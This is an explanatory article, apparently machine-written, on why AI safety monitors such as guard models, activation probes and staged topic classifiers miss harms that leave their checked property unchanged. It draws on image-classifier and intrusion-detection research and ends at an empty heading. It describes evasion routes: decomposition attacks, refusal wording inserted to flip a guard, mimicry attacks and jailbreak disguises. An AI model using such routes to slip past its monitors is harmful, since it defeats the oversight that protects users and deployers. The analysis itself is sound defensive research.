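# Safety monitors that check one property, and the harms that leave it unchanged

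## What does it mean for a monitor to check one property?

A safety monitor reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Deployers add monitors because attackers keep finding ways round the training that developers use to make models refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes such safeguards as widely used and often effective, but imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

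Monitors can run at several points. An input filter reads what the user sends before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer before the user does. Many of these filters are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. When the model works as an agent, running commands or moving money for its user, a monitor can also read each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes monitors at two of these points in the coding agent Claude Code. One scans the files and web pages that the agent reads, looking for prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside content that an agent follows). The other judges the agent's commands before they run.

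A reward model plays a similar role during training. It scores a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. A reward model doesn't raise an alarm, but its score can depend on as few properties of an answer as a filter's decision does.

A monitor's checked property is the feature its verdict depends on, such as the topic of a request, the rudeness of a text or the name of the tool an agent calls. This may differ from the monitor's label, which names what its builders want it to detect, such as "harmful content" or "dangerous action".

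### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

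Claude Code's command monitor shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Its fast filter, which is instructed to err towards blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary commands from Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. A slower second stage then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous commands, but the increase is expected because a stage that can only cancel alarms will cancel some correct ones.

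*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to choose a threshold. The method tries thresholds on labelled cases that resemble the expected traffic, then keeps the one that flags the most cases while its false-alarm rate, with a small correction for sample size, stays under a chosen ceiling. The rate stayed under the ceiling in the paper's tests, but setting the threshold this way did not make up for a weak score. On a model's solutions to mathematics problems, with about 30% false alarms allowed, a scorer trained to judge each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the model's own confidence in its words, with a threshold set the same way, caught around half.

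### One property, one verdict

The reason is short enough to write out. Let x be a case: a message, an answer, or an action with its context. Let f(x) be its checked property, with everything else about the case thrown away. Let s be the scoring rule and t the threshold. The monitor flags x exactly when

s(f(x)) ≥ t.

If a harmful case a and a harmless case b have f(a) = f(b), then s(f(a)) = s(f(b)) for any s. If this shared score reaches t, the monitor flags both cases and b is a false positive; otherwise it passes both and misses a. Changing t only changes which error the monitor makes, and training that improves s but leaves f the same only changes the score that a and b share. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. A monitor that flags this value with probability p misses a with probability 1 − p and wrongly flags b with probability p, so the two error probabilities always sum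 to one.

When a passes in this way, it is a property-preserving miss, meaning a harmful case that passes because the checked property looks the same as it does in harmless cases. The property that stays the same between b and a is called the invariant.

Claude Code's command monitor has such a pair by design. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's tools from the monitor's input so that hostile text in them cannot influence it. This also removes information about provenance, the record of where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never gave, it may have looked the number up properly or made it up, and the monitor's input is the same in both cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for the protection.

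La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a version of the argument for conversations. They study what is elsewhere called a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. If the same message is innocent in one conversation and completes the harm in another, a defender that reads only the latest message cannot guarantee zero failures and still be of any use in the innocent conversation. They also state that a summary of the conversation avoids this problem only if any two histories with the same summary have the same answer to whether replying is safe. The same test applies to any f.

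### A thousand payments

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls to a payment tool. In 990 of them, the money goes where the user intended, and in the other 10, an attacker has diverted it to another account. The tool's name is the same in every call, so a monitor that checks only the name must either allow all of them or block all of them.

The monitor could check either of two other properties. Suppose 6 of the 10 diverted payments exceed some limit, as do 99 ordinary ones. Suppose also that all 10 diverted payments go to accounts missing from the company's list of approved payees, as do 20 ordinary payments to new suppliers.

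| Rule | Diverted payments flagged (of 10) | Ordinary payments flagged (of 990) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name: pass all | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tool name: block all | 10 | 990 | 100% | 100% |
| Tool name: flag a random tenth (on average) | 1 | 99 | 10% | 10% |
| Amount over the limit | 6 | 99 | 60% | 10% |
| Recipient not on the list | 10 | 20 | 100% | 2% |

The rule that passes everything is right on 99% of the calls, so plain accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. The recipient rule does far better, but it too misses harms that don't change whether the recipient is on the list. If an attacker redirects one supplier's money to another approved supplier, the payment passes.

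Similarly, the same code upload command can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the code goes to a private or a public repository. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic made this and similar additions after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the monitor with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on such cases fell from 12% to 7%. It is unknown how much of the fall is due to the destination check alone.

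The tool's name is still the right property to check for some rules, such as one that the agent should never pay anyone. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows formally that a monitor that halts a program whenever its next action is on a fixed list of harmful actions makes no errors, provided that it observes every action and can stop it. The guarantee can fail when every operation is ordinary and the harm lies in what the program writes.

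### How much a property allows

Most properties separate harmful cases from harmless ones better than the tool's name does, but not perfectly. A monitor can rank the values of f by the ratio of their frequency among harmful cases to their frequency among harmless ones, then flag values from the highest ratio down until it reaches its false positive limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule that uses only f achieves higher recall at the same false positive rate.

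The size of the advantage is also limited, because recall minus the false-positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the harmful and harmless distributions of f. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of values. The bound holds because the values a monitor flags are one such set. In the payments example, the distance is 0 for the tool's name, 0.5 for the amount rule and 0.98 for the payee list.

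Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this bound experimentally. A service states a piece of personal data to a customer, and a monitor must decide whether the value belongs to that customer or has leaked from another one. Xu first drew the values so that the customer's own data and leaked data looked exactly alike, and nine language models acting as monitors inevitably scored at chance. Xu then made the leaks visible by using values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program scored 100% on this version, while the nine models averaged 60.9%.

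The argument above needs care because a monitor's verdict may not depend on everything the monitor receives. Training or instruction can close that gap. When Xu added one sentence telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, the average for seven of them rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference where own and leaked values looked alike. These models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may need less prompting. The result at chance will still hold for newer models, because it follows from the bound.

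Reading more of the reply can also produce many false alarms. In a further test, Xu had the monitors compare two runs of the same request. Comparing only the value the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Flagging any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because harmless replies vary too.

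### Two ways for verdict and harm to come apart

A monitor is over-sensitive when its verdict changes but the harm does not, and over-invariant when the harm changes but its verdict does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tightened it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by limiting how far the two inputs may differ, because otherwise any misclassified input would count as over-invariance relative to some unrelated one. They also proved that building a distance measure that always respects the true labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. For text and actions, the practical substitute for such a measure is the matched pair, two cases built to differ in only one chosen respect.

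Over-sensitivity is easy to observe in guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. A guard called Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The paper's own guard flagged none of them, so this over-sensitivity is avoidable.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found both failures in the same kind of monitor. Their activation probes had largely learned phrasing and trigger words. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but when the researchers replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the results. On harmful requests from collections absent from training, recall was at most 44% and in one case zero.

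A single miss can show both over-sensitivity and over-invariance, so the two terms are not equivalent to false positives and misses. Suppose a monitor flags a harmful request but passes a politer version of it. This shows over-sensitivity, because the verdict changed even though the harm did not. It also shows over-invariance, because the polite harmful request gets the same verdict as a harmless request in the same tone. The first description suggests stopping the monitor from reacting to tone, and the second suggests giving it an input that does change with harm. A monitor that gets only the first repair may end up reacting to nothing useful.

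### Why the checked property drifts from the intended one

A trained monitor learns whatever separated the harmful from the harmless examples in its training data, which may be phrasing or something else other than harm. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once an incidental feature fits most of the examples, the training error on them is already small, so there is little left to push the classifier towards the real feature. It then memorises the exceptions. The classifier does well on tests with similar data, but a modest change in the data can make it fail. Word lists make this more likely. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that if every training prompt that mentions malware is labelled "unsafe", the guard reaches high recall but also turns away teachers and journalists.

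*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such shortcut to a guard's training data. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guards, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A guard can therefore do well in training by treating refusal language as a sign of safety. The researchers inserted refusal wording into harmful responses without removing the harmful content. For 37.7% of the harmful responses, at least one of three insertions flipped the verdict of the guard trained on this set from harmful to unharmful. Control sentences did so for 0.7%. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses flipped on about 5%, close to their own control rates. Those guards also differ from the first in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation that training data caused the shortcut but doesn't prove it.

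A monitor with written rules can still misjudge the property it checks. Claude Code's command monitor is instructed to judge authority, meaning whether the user or the system's rules permitted an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but misjudged consent. It treated a general request to tidy up some work, or one earlier approval, as permission for a much more drastic step. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

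## Where was this failure seen before language models?

Researchers in two older fields found that monitors can miss harms that leave the checked property unchanged before anyone built a guard model. Computer security researchers had faced this problem since the early days of software that watches other software for break-ins, and image classifier researchers described it in 2018. Both fields also attempted repairs, which are as informative as the failure.

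### Images that change while the scores stay fixed

Early research on fooling image classifiers was mostly about over-sensitivity to changes too small for a person to notice. In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues looked for the opposite failure. They built an invertible network, whose output contains enough numbers to reconstruct the input image exactly. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classification uses only 1,000 of the output numbers, one score for each class.

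The researchers took the class scores from one photograph and the numbers the classifier ignores from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The researchers could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet18, a common network of the time. A search-based version of the test gave nearly the same result on a larger standard network that cannot be run backwards.

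Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the usual training objective, which does not discourage shortcuts. To test this, they added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, placed so that its position identified the digit. A standard network classified every training image correctly but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57.1%. When the researchers also penalised it for leaving information about the class in the ignored numbers, the error rate fell, but only to 34.7%.

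### A repair that made things worse

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that training a classifier to keep its answer under small changes, the obvious defence against over-sensitivity, can increase over-invariance. In the extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer resists every small change but is useless. A more realistic classifier turns every pixel fully black or white before reading a digit. Small changes in brightness then have no effect, but faint strokes also vanish, so an image people read as a one can become identical to an image they read as a four. The black-and-white version is the checked property f(x), which is the same for both images.

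Their evidence was weaker than their argument. They changed a few pixels in images of digits until people read the digits differently, then compared classifiers' labels with the new human labels. An undefended network agreed with people on 54% of these images, and five networks built to resist small changes agreed on 27% to 58%.

Tramèr and colleagues ran a fuller version in 2020. They took 100 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used an algorithm to make each one resemble a different digit, within a limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

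When each pixel's brightness could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%. When the limit was instead on the number of changed pixels, the 2020 paper reports success on 55 of 100 images, typically with about 25 of the 784 pixels changed. The true count is probably 48, the number in the text of the 2019 paper, because the 2020 paper also lists 34 images that kept their label and 18 without agreement, which leaves 48 of the 100.

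On the successful few-pixel images, the undefended network in this study agreed with people 80% of the time, while the robust networks again scored between 27% and 58%. The undefended network in the earlier study agreed only 54% of the time, so the size of the gap evidently depends on the network chosen for comparison. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, and agreement with people on the altered digits fell as those changes grew.

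They also tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, its designers had proved that no brightness change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its answer from the original label. On the algorithm's 100 altered images, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched the label that people now gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the guarantee rests on the assumption that the right answer stays the same within the limit, which is false for many of these images.

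### Why no radius works

The formal argument behind these results starts with an image x of a 3, which the classifier labels correctly. The distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. Suppose the nearest image that people read as another digit is a 5 at distance 20, and the same 3 moved slightly to one side is at distance 60, because moving a digit changes many pixels. Robust training trains the classifier to give the same answer for every image within a chosen radius r of x.

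1. If r is below 20, the requirement covers neither image. The classifier may still misread the shifted 3, which would be over-sensitivity.
2. If r is 20 or more, the 5 falls inside the radius. A classifier that meets the requirement must call it a 3, which is over-invariance.
3. Protecting the shifted 3 takes a radius of at least 60, and every such radius also includes the 5.

The argument depends on the trainer using a single distance measure that is misaligned with the true labels, meaning that some image with the same label as the original is farther from it than some image with a different label. Simple pixel distances are clearly misaligned in this way. The word "trade-off" also overstates the conflict, because the error in step 1 is possible but not certain, and a classifier that matched people's labels everywhere would make neither error. The fault lies in the training target, because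 no choice of r specifies that classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy dataset with two important features to explain how an over-invariant classifier can still do well on ordinary tests. The first feature is either −½ or +½, and its sign is the true label. The second is either −1 or +1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general. In the tidied dataset used for training and testing, however, it nearly always has the same sign as the first. Noise of up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second, so training against such noise favours a classifier that uses only the second. This classifier scores almost perfectly on the dataset, with or without noise, yet an attacker can always change the true label without changing the classifier's output. The number of bright pixels in MNIST is similar to the second feature, because it predicts an 8 far better than it presumably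 would in handwriting generally.

The toy example suggests varying the incidental features during training so that the classifier cannot rely on them. When the researchers rotated and shifted the training digits, the robust networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

Later work has not removed the problem. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on both kinds of altered image and found that the two should be mixed rather than given one after the other. They also found that the algorithm from earlier work did not label its altered images correctly, so they used human labels. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reported large visible changes that left the output of common image networks,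 including the newer vision transformers, almost unchanged. Networks trained to resist small changes still gave high-confidence outputs for changes far larger than those they were trained to resist.

### Watching what a program asks for

An earlier case of this failure comes from intrusion detection. A program opens files and sends data over a network through requests to the operating system, known as system calls. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded the calls that a program made in normal use and stored every sequence of consecutive calls of a short, fixed length. If a program calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, the sequences of length three are open–read–mmap, read–mmap–mmap and mmap–mmap–open. (mmap places a file in memory.) In later runs, any sequence missing from the store counted as a mismatch, and many mismatches suggested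 a break-in. For the mail program sendmail, the store held 1,318 sequences of ten calls.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) looked back on the method ten years later in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*. They explain that a good detector needs a characteristic that is stable in legitimate use and disturbed by attacks. Server programs repeat a few tasks, so their system-call sequences are stable, and many attacks push a program into code that it rarely runs. The method detected a wide range of attacks, as well as innocent faults such as failed print jobs.

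To keep the method simple, Hofmeyr and colleagues ignored the arguments of each call, such as which file to open or which address to contact. They said that some intrusions might only show up in other aspects of a program's behaviour. Other researchers soon confirmed this with mimicry attacks, in which an intruder does harm through a sequence of calls that also occurs in normal runs. Forrest and colleagues point out that these attacks are limited because the intruder must be able to insert code into the program and must know what is normal on the particular machine. Normal behaviour varies a lot between machines. Only 29% of the sequences that one printing program produced at MIT also appeared in its record at the University of New Mexico.

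Lengthening the window counters mimicry only within limits, as Li and Das (2018) show in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*. To catch an attack without false alarms, the window must be at least as long as the shortest sequence in the attack that is absent from the training record. It must also be short enough that every sequence of that length in new, harmless runs is already in the record. For example, if letters stand for calls, the training record might be aba, a new harmless run baba and an attack ababa. Every sequence of one or two calls in the attack is in the record, so windows of those lengths miss it. A window of three detects the unfamiliar sequence bab, but bab also occurs in the harmless run, so no length catches the attack without a false alarm. Mimicry works by making the shortest unfamiliar sequence longer than the window.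 If the attack contains no unfamiliar sequence, no window will detect it.

### A camera that uploads to the wrong place

In *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection*, Yoon, Mohan and colleagues (2015) tested two monitors, each checking a different property, against the same attacks. Their test program ran on a simulated device. Every second it took a photograph, compressed it, uploaded it to a base station and wrote a log entry, except that it skipped the upload in a random half of the runs. One monitor counted how often each type of system call occurred in a run and compared the counts with those from 2,000 normal runs. The other checked each call against the calls just before it, using a history of up to three or up to five calls. The researchers ran each attack 300 times.

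| Attack | Call counts | Sequence, up to 3 earlier calls | Sequence, up to 5 earlier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends login details to an outside server | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sends the photo to an outside server after the normal upload | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sends the photo to an outside server when the normal upload was skipped | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Blanks the photo in memory | 100% | 0% | 100% |
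| Opens a command shell | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The counting monitor's false-positive rate was 1.75%. A looser threshold cut this to 0.85% without changing any of the detection rates, so the threshold does not explain the one bad result. When the program skips its own upload and the attack sends the photo elsewhere, the run contains the same types of call as an ordinary run with an upload. The difference is in the destination, which is an argument, and both monitors read only the types of call. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the two monitors together, but that adds almost nothing here because neither reads arguments.

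The attack that blanks the photo makes no system calls of its own, but two of the three monitor settings caught it every time because it changed the file's size. A blank image compresses to 15 KB, while normal photos took between 27 and 97 KB, so the program made fewer calls to read and write the file. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that swapping in another photo of similar compressed size could have escaped the counting monitor, and that altering the photo after compression would have too.

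### What the extra detail cost

Defenders responded by also recording each call's arguments, which show the file or address involved. By comparing arguments between calls, a monitor can follow the flow of data and check, for example, that the photo goes to the base station. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2018) write in *Extended Abstract* that arguments are difficult to use because they come in many forms. Each type needs hand-written rules, which people make mistakes in writing. A program can learn call sequences with much less help.

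Yi and colleagues instead recorded branches, the points at which a program jumps from one instruction to another. A list of call types doesn't show whether a call succeeded or failed, but a branch record can. For one call to open a file, the records of success and failure diverged at the 23rd branch, after which the successful call went through 364 more branches and the failed one through 159. Special processor features keep the overhead of recording low, but there are several orders of magnitude more possible branches than system calls, so the researchers needed a neural network to model them. The network separated attacks from normal runs well on three server programs. It also flagged some rare but harmless events, such as the crash of a computer that one of the programs was monitoring.

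They had not yet tried the method on working mimicry attacks, and they accept that an attacker could in theory imitate branches too. They claim that more detailed records leave an attacker less room. That seems right, but it is not a guarantee, and the extra detail requires more computing, training data and rules. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) found that most detectors in use still looked for known attacks, while detectors that learn normal behaviour raised more false alarms. In a later system, Forrest and colleagues made false alarms less disruptive by slowing a suspicious program down in proportion to its recent anomalies, instead of stopping it.

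### How far the comparison goes

The argument that one property gives one verdict does not depend on pixels or system calls. A payment that a monitor judges by the tool's name is the same kind of case as the black-and-white digits and the diverted photo. Otherwise, the two histories apply only partly to learned text monitors.

The image trade-off arises whenever a trainer treats a set of changes as harmless and some of them are not. A pixel radius creates such a set automatically. Rewording can create one too, if trainers label every new version of a safe request as safe even though some versions have changed its meaning. But trainers don't have to use a radius for a text monitor. They can check the label of each version separately, and a version that has become harmful is then a useful training example. For text, the trade-off is therefore an avoidable risk of careless labelling. The faulty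 labels that Rauter and colleagues found show that trainers need to check carefully.

The percentages from the digit experiments shouldn't be generalized to other data. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers had been made strongly resistant to small changes, and they expected the trade-off to become visible on other datasets only when classifiers there became similarly resistant. Pixels can also change by tiny amounts, which makes it possible to match a thousand scores exactly. Words can't be adjusted as finely, so exact matches are probably rarer in text. But a monitor can miss harmful text without an exact match, because the text's score only has to fall on the same side of the threshold as the harmless text's score.

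Intrusion detection's advice to look for a property that is stable in normal use and disturbed by harm applies directly to language models, but its assumption of a fixed program does not. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to watch programs partly because people behave much less regularly, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may fail on software with frequent user interaction. Chat users and general-purpose agents are similarly irregular, so a record of their normal behaviour would either be very broad or cause many false alarms. Learning normal behaviour is more promising for an agent that does the same routine job every night, because such an agent is much closer to the camera program.

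Text monitors also lack some of the protection that earlier monitors got from differences between machines. An intruder who had studied one university's printing program knew little about what was normal at another. When many companies download the same guard model, an attacker can study one copy and use the results against all of those companies, unless they add their own checks.

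## What do filters for topic and toxicity catch, and what do they miss?

Most content filters start from a taxonomy, a written list of harm categories, such as hate or self-harm, that describes what belongs in each. People or language models sort example texts into the categories, and developers train a classifier on the sorted examples. The classifier then scores new text for each category.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that developers can call to check any text. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, hate, instructions for self-harm, graphic violence and "illicit" content (help with wrongdoing). Each category also has a yes-or-no flag, but OpenAI does not publish the thresholds behind the flags.

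Saglam and Kalogerias needed one number per text, so they took the highest of the category scores:

h(y) = max over categories c of s_c(y).

Under this rule, a text counts as safe only if it scores low in every category, so each added category can catch more harm but can also add false alarms. If each of 13 categories wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts, the combined rule would wrongly flag between 0.5% and 6.5% of them, depending on how much the errors overlapped. A harm that fits none of the categories may score low on all 13, and lowering the thresholds would catch it only by accident.

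One category name can cover two different things. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's safety tests, OpenAI renamed the "violence" category to "gore" to distinguish it from requests for help with violent crime. A description of a battlefield can be gory without helping anyone commit a crime, and a calm question about planning an attack contains no gore.

### Rude words and harmful content

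Toxicity scores come from the moderation of online comments, where rudeness and abuse were themselves the harm, so a filter that learned to spot insults, slurs and threats was checking roughly the right property. With AI assistants, abusive wording is a much less reliable sign of harm.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mild wording | A recipe | A courteous script for cheating a pensioner out of her savings |
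| Violent or rude wording | A murder scene in a novel, or a question about killing a frozen computer program | A threat to a named person |

A filter that checks only wording can tell polite text from toxic text (the rows of this table) but not harmful text from harmless text (the columns). It catches the threat, misses the script and wrongly flags the novel. How much these errors matter depends on how much traffic falls in each of the four cells. Assistants are usually polite, so most of their harmful answers probably fall in the top row, where a low toxicity score is very weak evidence that an answer is harmless.

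Saglam and Kalogerias make the same point about polite, profanity-free answers that give detailed instructions for a crime, although they do not measure how often filters miss them. The Moderation API's "illicit" categories partly address this gap because they concern what a text helps someone do. They work only if the classifier has learned to recognise that help, and not just the vocabulary that usually comes with it.

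The opposite error, flagging harmless text, is better documented. The Granite guard and the activation probes described earlier both flagged such text because of its wording.

### Products that flag the disguise

Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, tested filters for both errors in January and February 2025 (*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, 2025). Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful ones. It also has more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of such prompts, worded to get a model past its safety training. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, from fraud to weapons.

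The researchers compared specialised products, including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard, with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The general models did clearly better with only a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. On plainly worded questions about malware and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the detection rates of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard fell to 0%. Specialised products also flagged questions in familiar jailbreak templates regardless of what was asked, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

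These products were evidently checking for the disguise, since they flagged a harmless request in the disguise and passed a harmful request without it. They also did not recognise other disguises reliably. LLM Guard did well on some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests in simple encodings.

The benchmark's overall score understates this problem. It gives a quarter of the weight to recall on harmful jailbreaks, a quarter to recall on plainly worded harmful prompts, and half to avoiding false positives on plainly worded harmless prompts. If the last part counts as one minus the false-positive rate, then

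score = ½ + ½ × (average recall − false-positive rate).

A filter that flags nothing scores 50%, as does one that flags everything. A pure jailbreak detector, which flags every prompt in jailbreak wording and no others, scores 75%. The hot chocolate error does not lower its score, because CeSIA did not score harmless prompts in jailbreak wording. CeSIA considered them ambiguous. Leaving them out is defensible for a ranking, but those prompts are the ones that show what a filter checks.

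The comparison is somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard and similar products, whose makers designed them to find jailbreaks and prompt injections. CeSIA replies that a deployed filter has to handle every kind of misuse. A customer who relies on one product as a complete defence would get the result BELLS measured. Llama Guard, a Meta guard model built to judge content, is a fairer comparison. CeSIA tested it only on plainly worded prompts, and it too did worse than the general models.

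The best of the specialised products was NVIDIA's NeMo, a set of instructions wrapped around a general model, by default the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its result supports the researchers' explanation that understanding content takes a capable general model. Even so, every system in the study detected 80% or less of the harmful prompts in at least one category. Combining the votes of three general models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but this test used only 100 prompts, too few to be sure of a four-point gain. All the models are now well out of date, and CeSIA had no access to the filters that the large AI companies use on their own products.

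The study's results are also a reason to run the check separately from the model that answers. On about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a prompt that it classified as harmful or refused one that it classified as benign. Mistral Large did so on more than half.

### Topic as a gate

Some severe harms are easier to catch by topic than by rudeness, because it is hard to explain how to grow a dangerous virus without writing about biology. In July 2025 OpenAI described a topic filter for such harms in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and uses tools for its user.

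A fast topical classifier first decides whether a piece of text is related to biology. If it isn't, the check ends there. If it is, the text goes to a slower reasoning monitor, a language model that works through OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats before giving a verdict. The taxonomy's main categories are:

- assistance associated with real weapons programmes, which has almost no legitimate use;
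- high-risk "dual use" help, which could enable someone to design, modify or spread a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine;
- low-risk material, such as general scientific explanations.

The system runs on all of the agent's traffic and scans the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

OpenAI tested the two stages separately. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class being tested for.

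| Stage | What it separates | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology from everything else | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology from other biology | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI gave the same figures in the system card for GPT-5, which used the same monitors. The topical classifier's low precision does little harm, because most of its false alarms only lead to an extra check by the reasoning monitor. False alarms by the reasoning monitor can block legitimate work, and OpenAI accepted more of them in exchange for higher recall.

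### Why the first stage limits the second

Let G be the event that the topical classifier passes a harmful text on, and M the event that the reasoning monitor then flags it. The recall of the whole system is

P(G and M) = P(G) × P(M given G) ≤ P(G).

The reasoning monitor receives only the texts that the topical classifier flags, so improving the monitor can't raise the system's recall above P(G). With the published figures, the recall of the two in series is 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804. Out of 1,000 harmful texts, the topical classifier would miss 40 and the reasoning monitor would miss about 156 of the remaining 960, leaving about 804 flagged. Most of the misses would therefore come from the reasoning monitor. A perfect reasoning monitor would raise the total flagged to 960, while a perfect topical classifier with the existing monitor would raise it only to 838.

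Multiplying the two stages' recall figures assumes that their errors are independent, but this assumption makes little difference. If both figures held for the same set of harmful texts, the combined recall would be between 79.8% and 83.8%, however the errors were related.

The more serious problem is that the figures come from different kinds of text. OpenAI measured the topical classifier on ordinary traffic, nearly all of it presumably harmless and labeled only by whether it was about biology. It measured the reasoning monitor on borderline cases and on successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor would probably do better on ordinary harmful requests. The topical classifier could do better on openly dangerous biology, which is full of technical terms, or much worse on requests whose writers had hidden the topic. The 80% therefore illustrates how the stages combine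 but does not estimate the share of harmful texts that OpenAI catches.

More recent system cards describe the same design. OpenAI applied it to cybersecurity in the card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as still in use for both fields. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the first stage for the two larger models. A new topical classifier reads the model's internal activations while an updated version of the older one still runs, and a text goes on to the reasoning monitor if either flags it. The system can therefore catch harmful text that only the new classifier flags, but it also sends more text to the slow reasoning monitor.

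For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the recall of the whole system on a challenging test set instead of the recall of each stage.

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Each overall figure is higher than both of its parts, so a case presumably counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. On that reading, the monitor missed 12.3% of biology prompts and 10.3% of answers. If these misses had been independent, both checks would have failed on 1.3% of cases. Both actually failed on 5.2%, about four times as many. In cybersecurity, both checks would have failed on 5.1% of cases if the misses had been independent, but they failed on 19.4%, nearly four times as many.

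In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raises recall only from 79.8% to 80.6%. Some of the overlap in what the two checks miss may come from borderline cases that any monitor would find difficult. But some overlap is also to be expected when the same system checks both the prompt and the answer for the same properties.

### Rules within one topic

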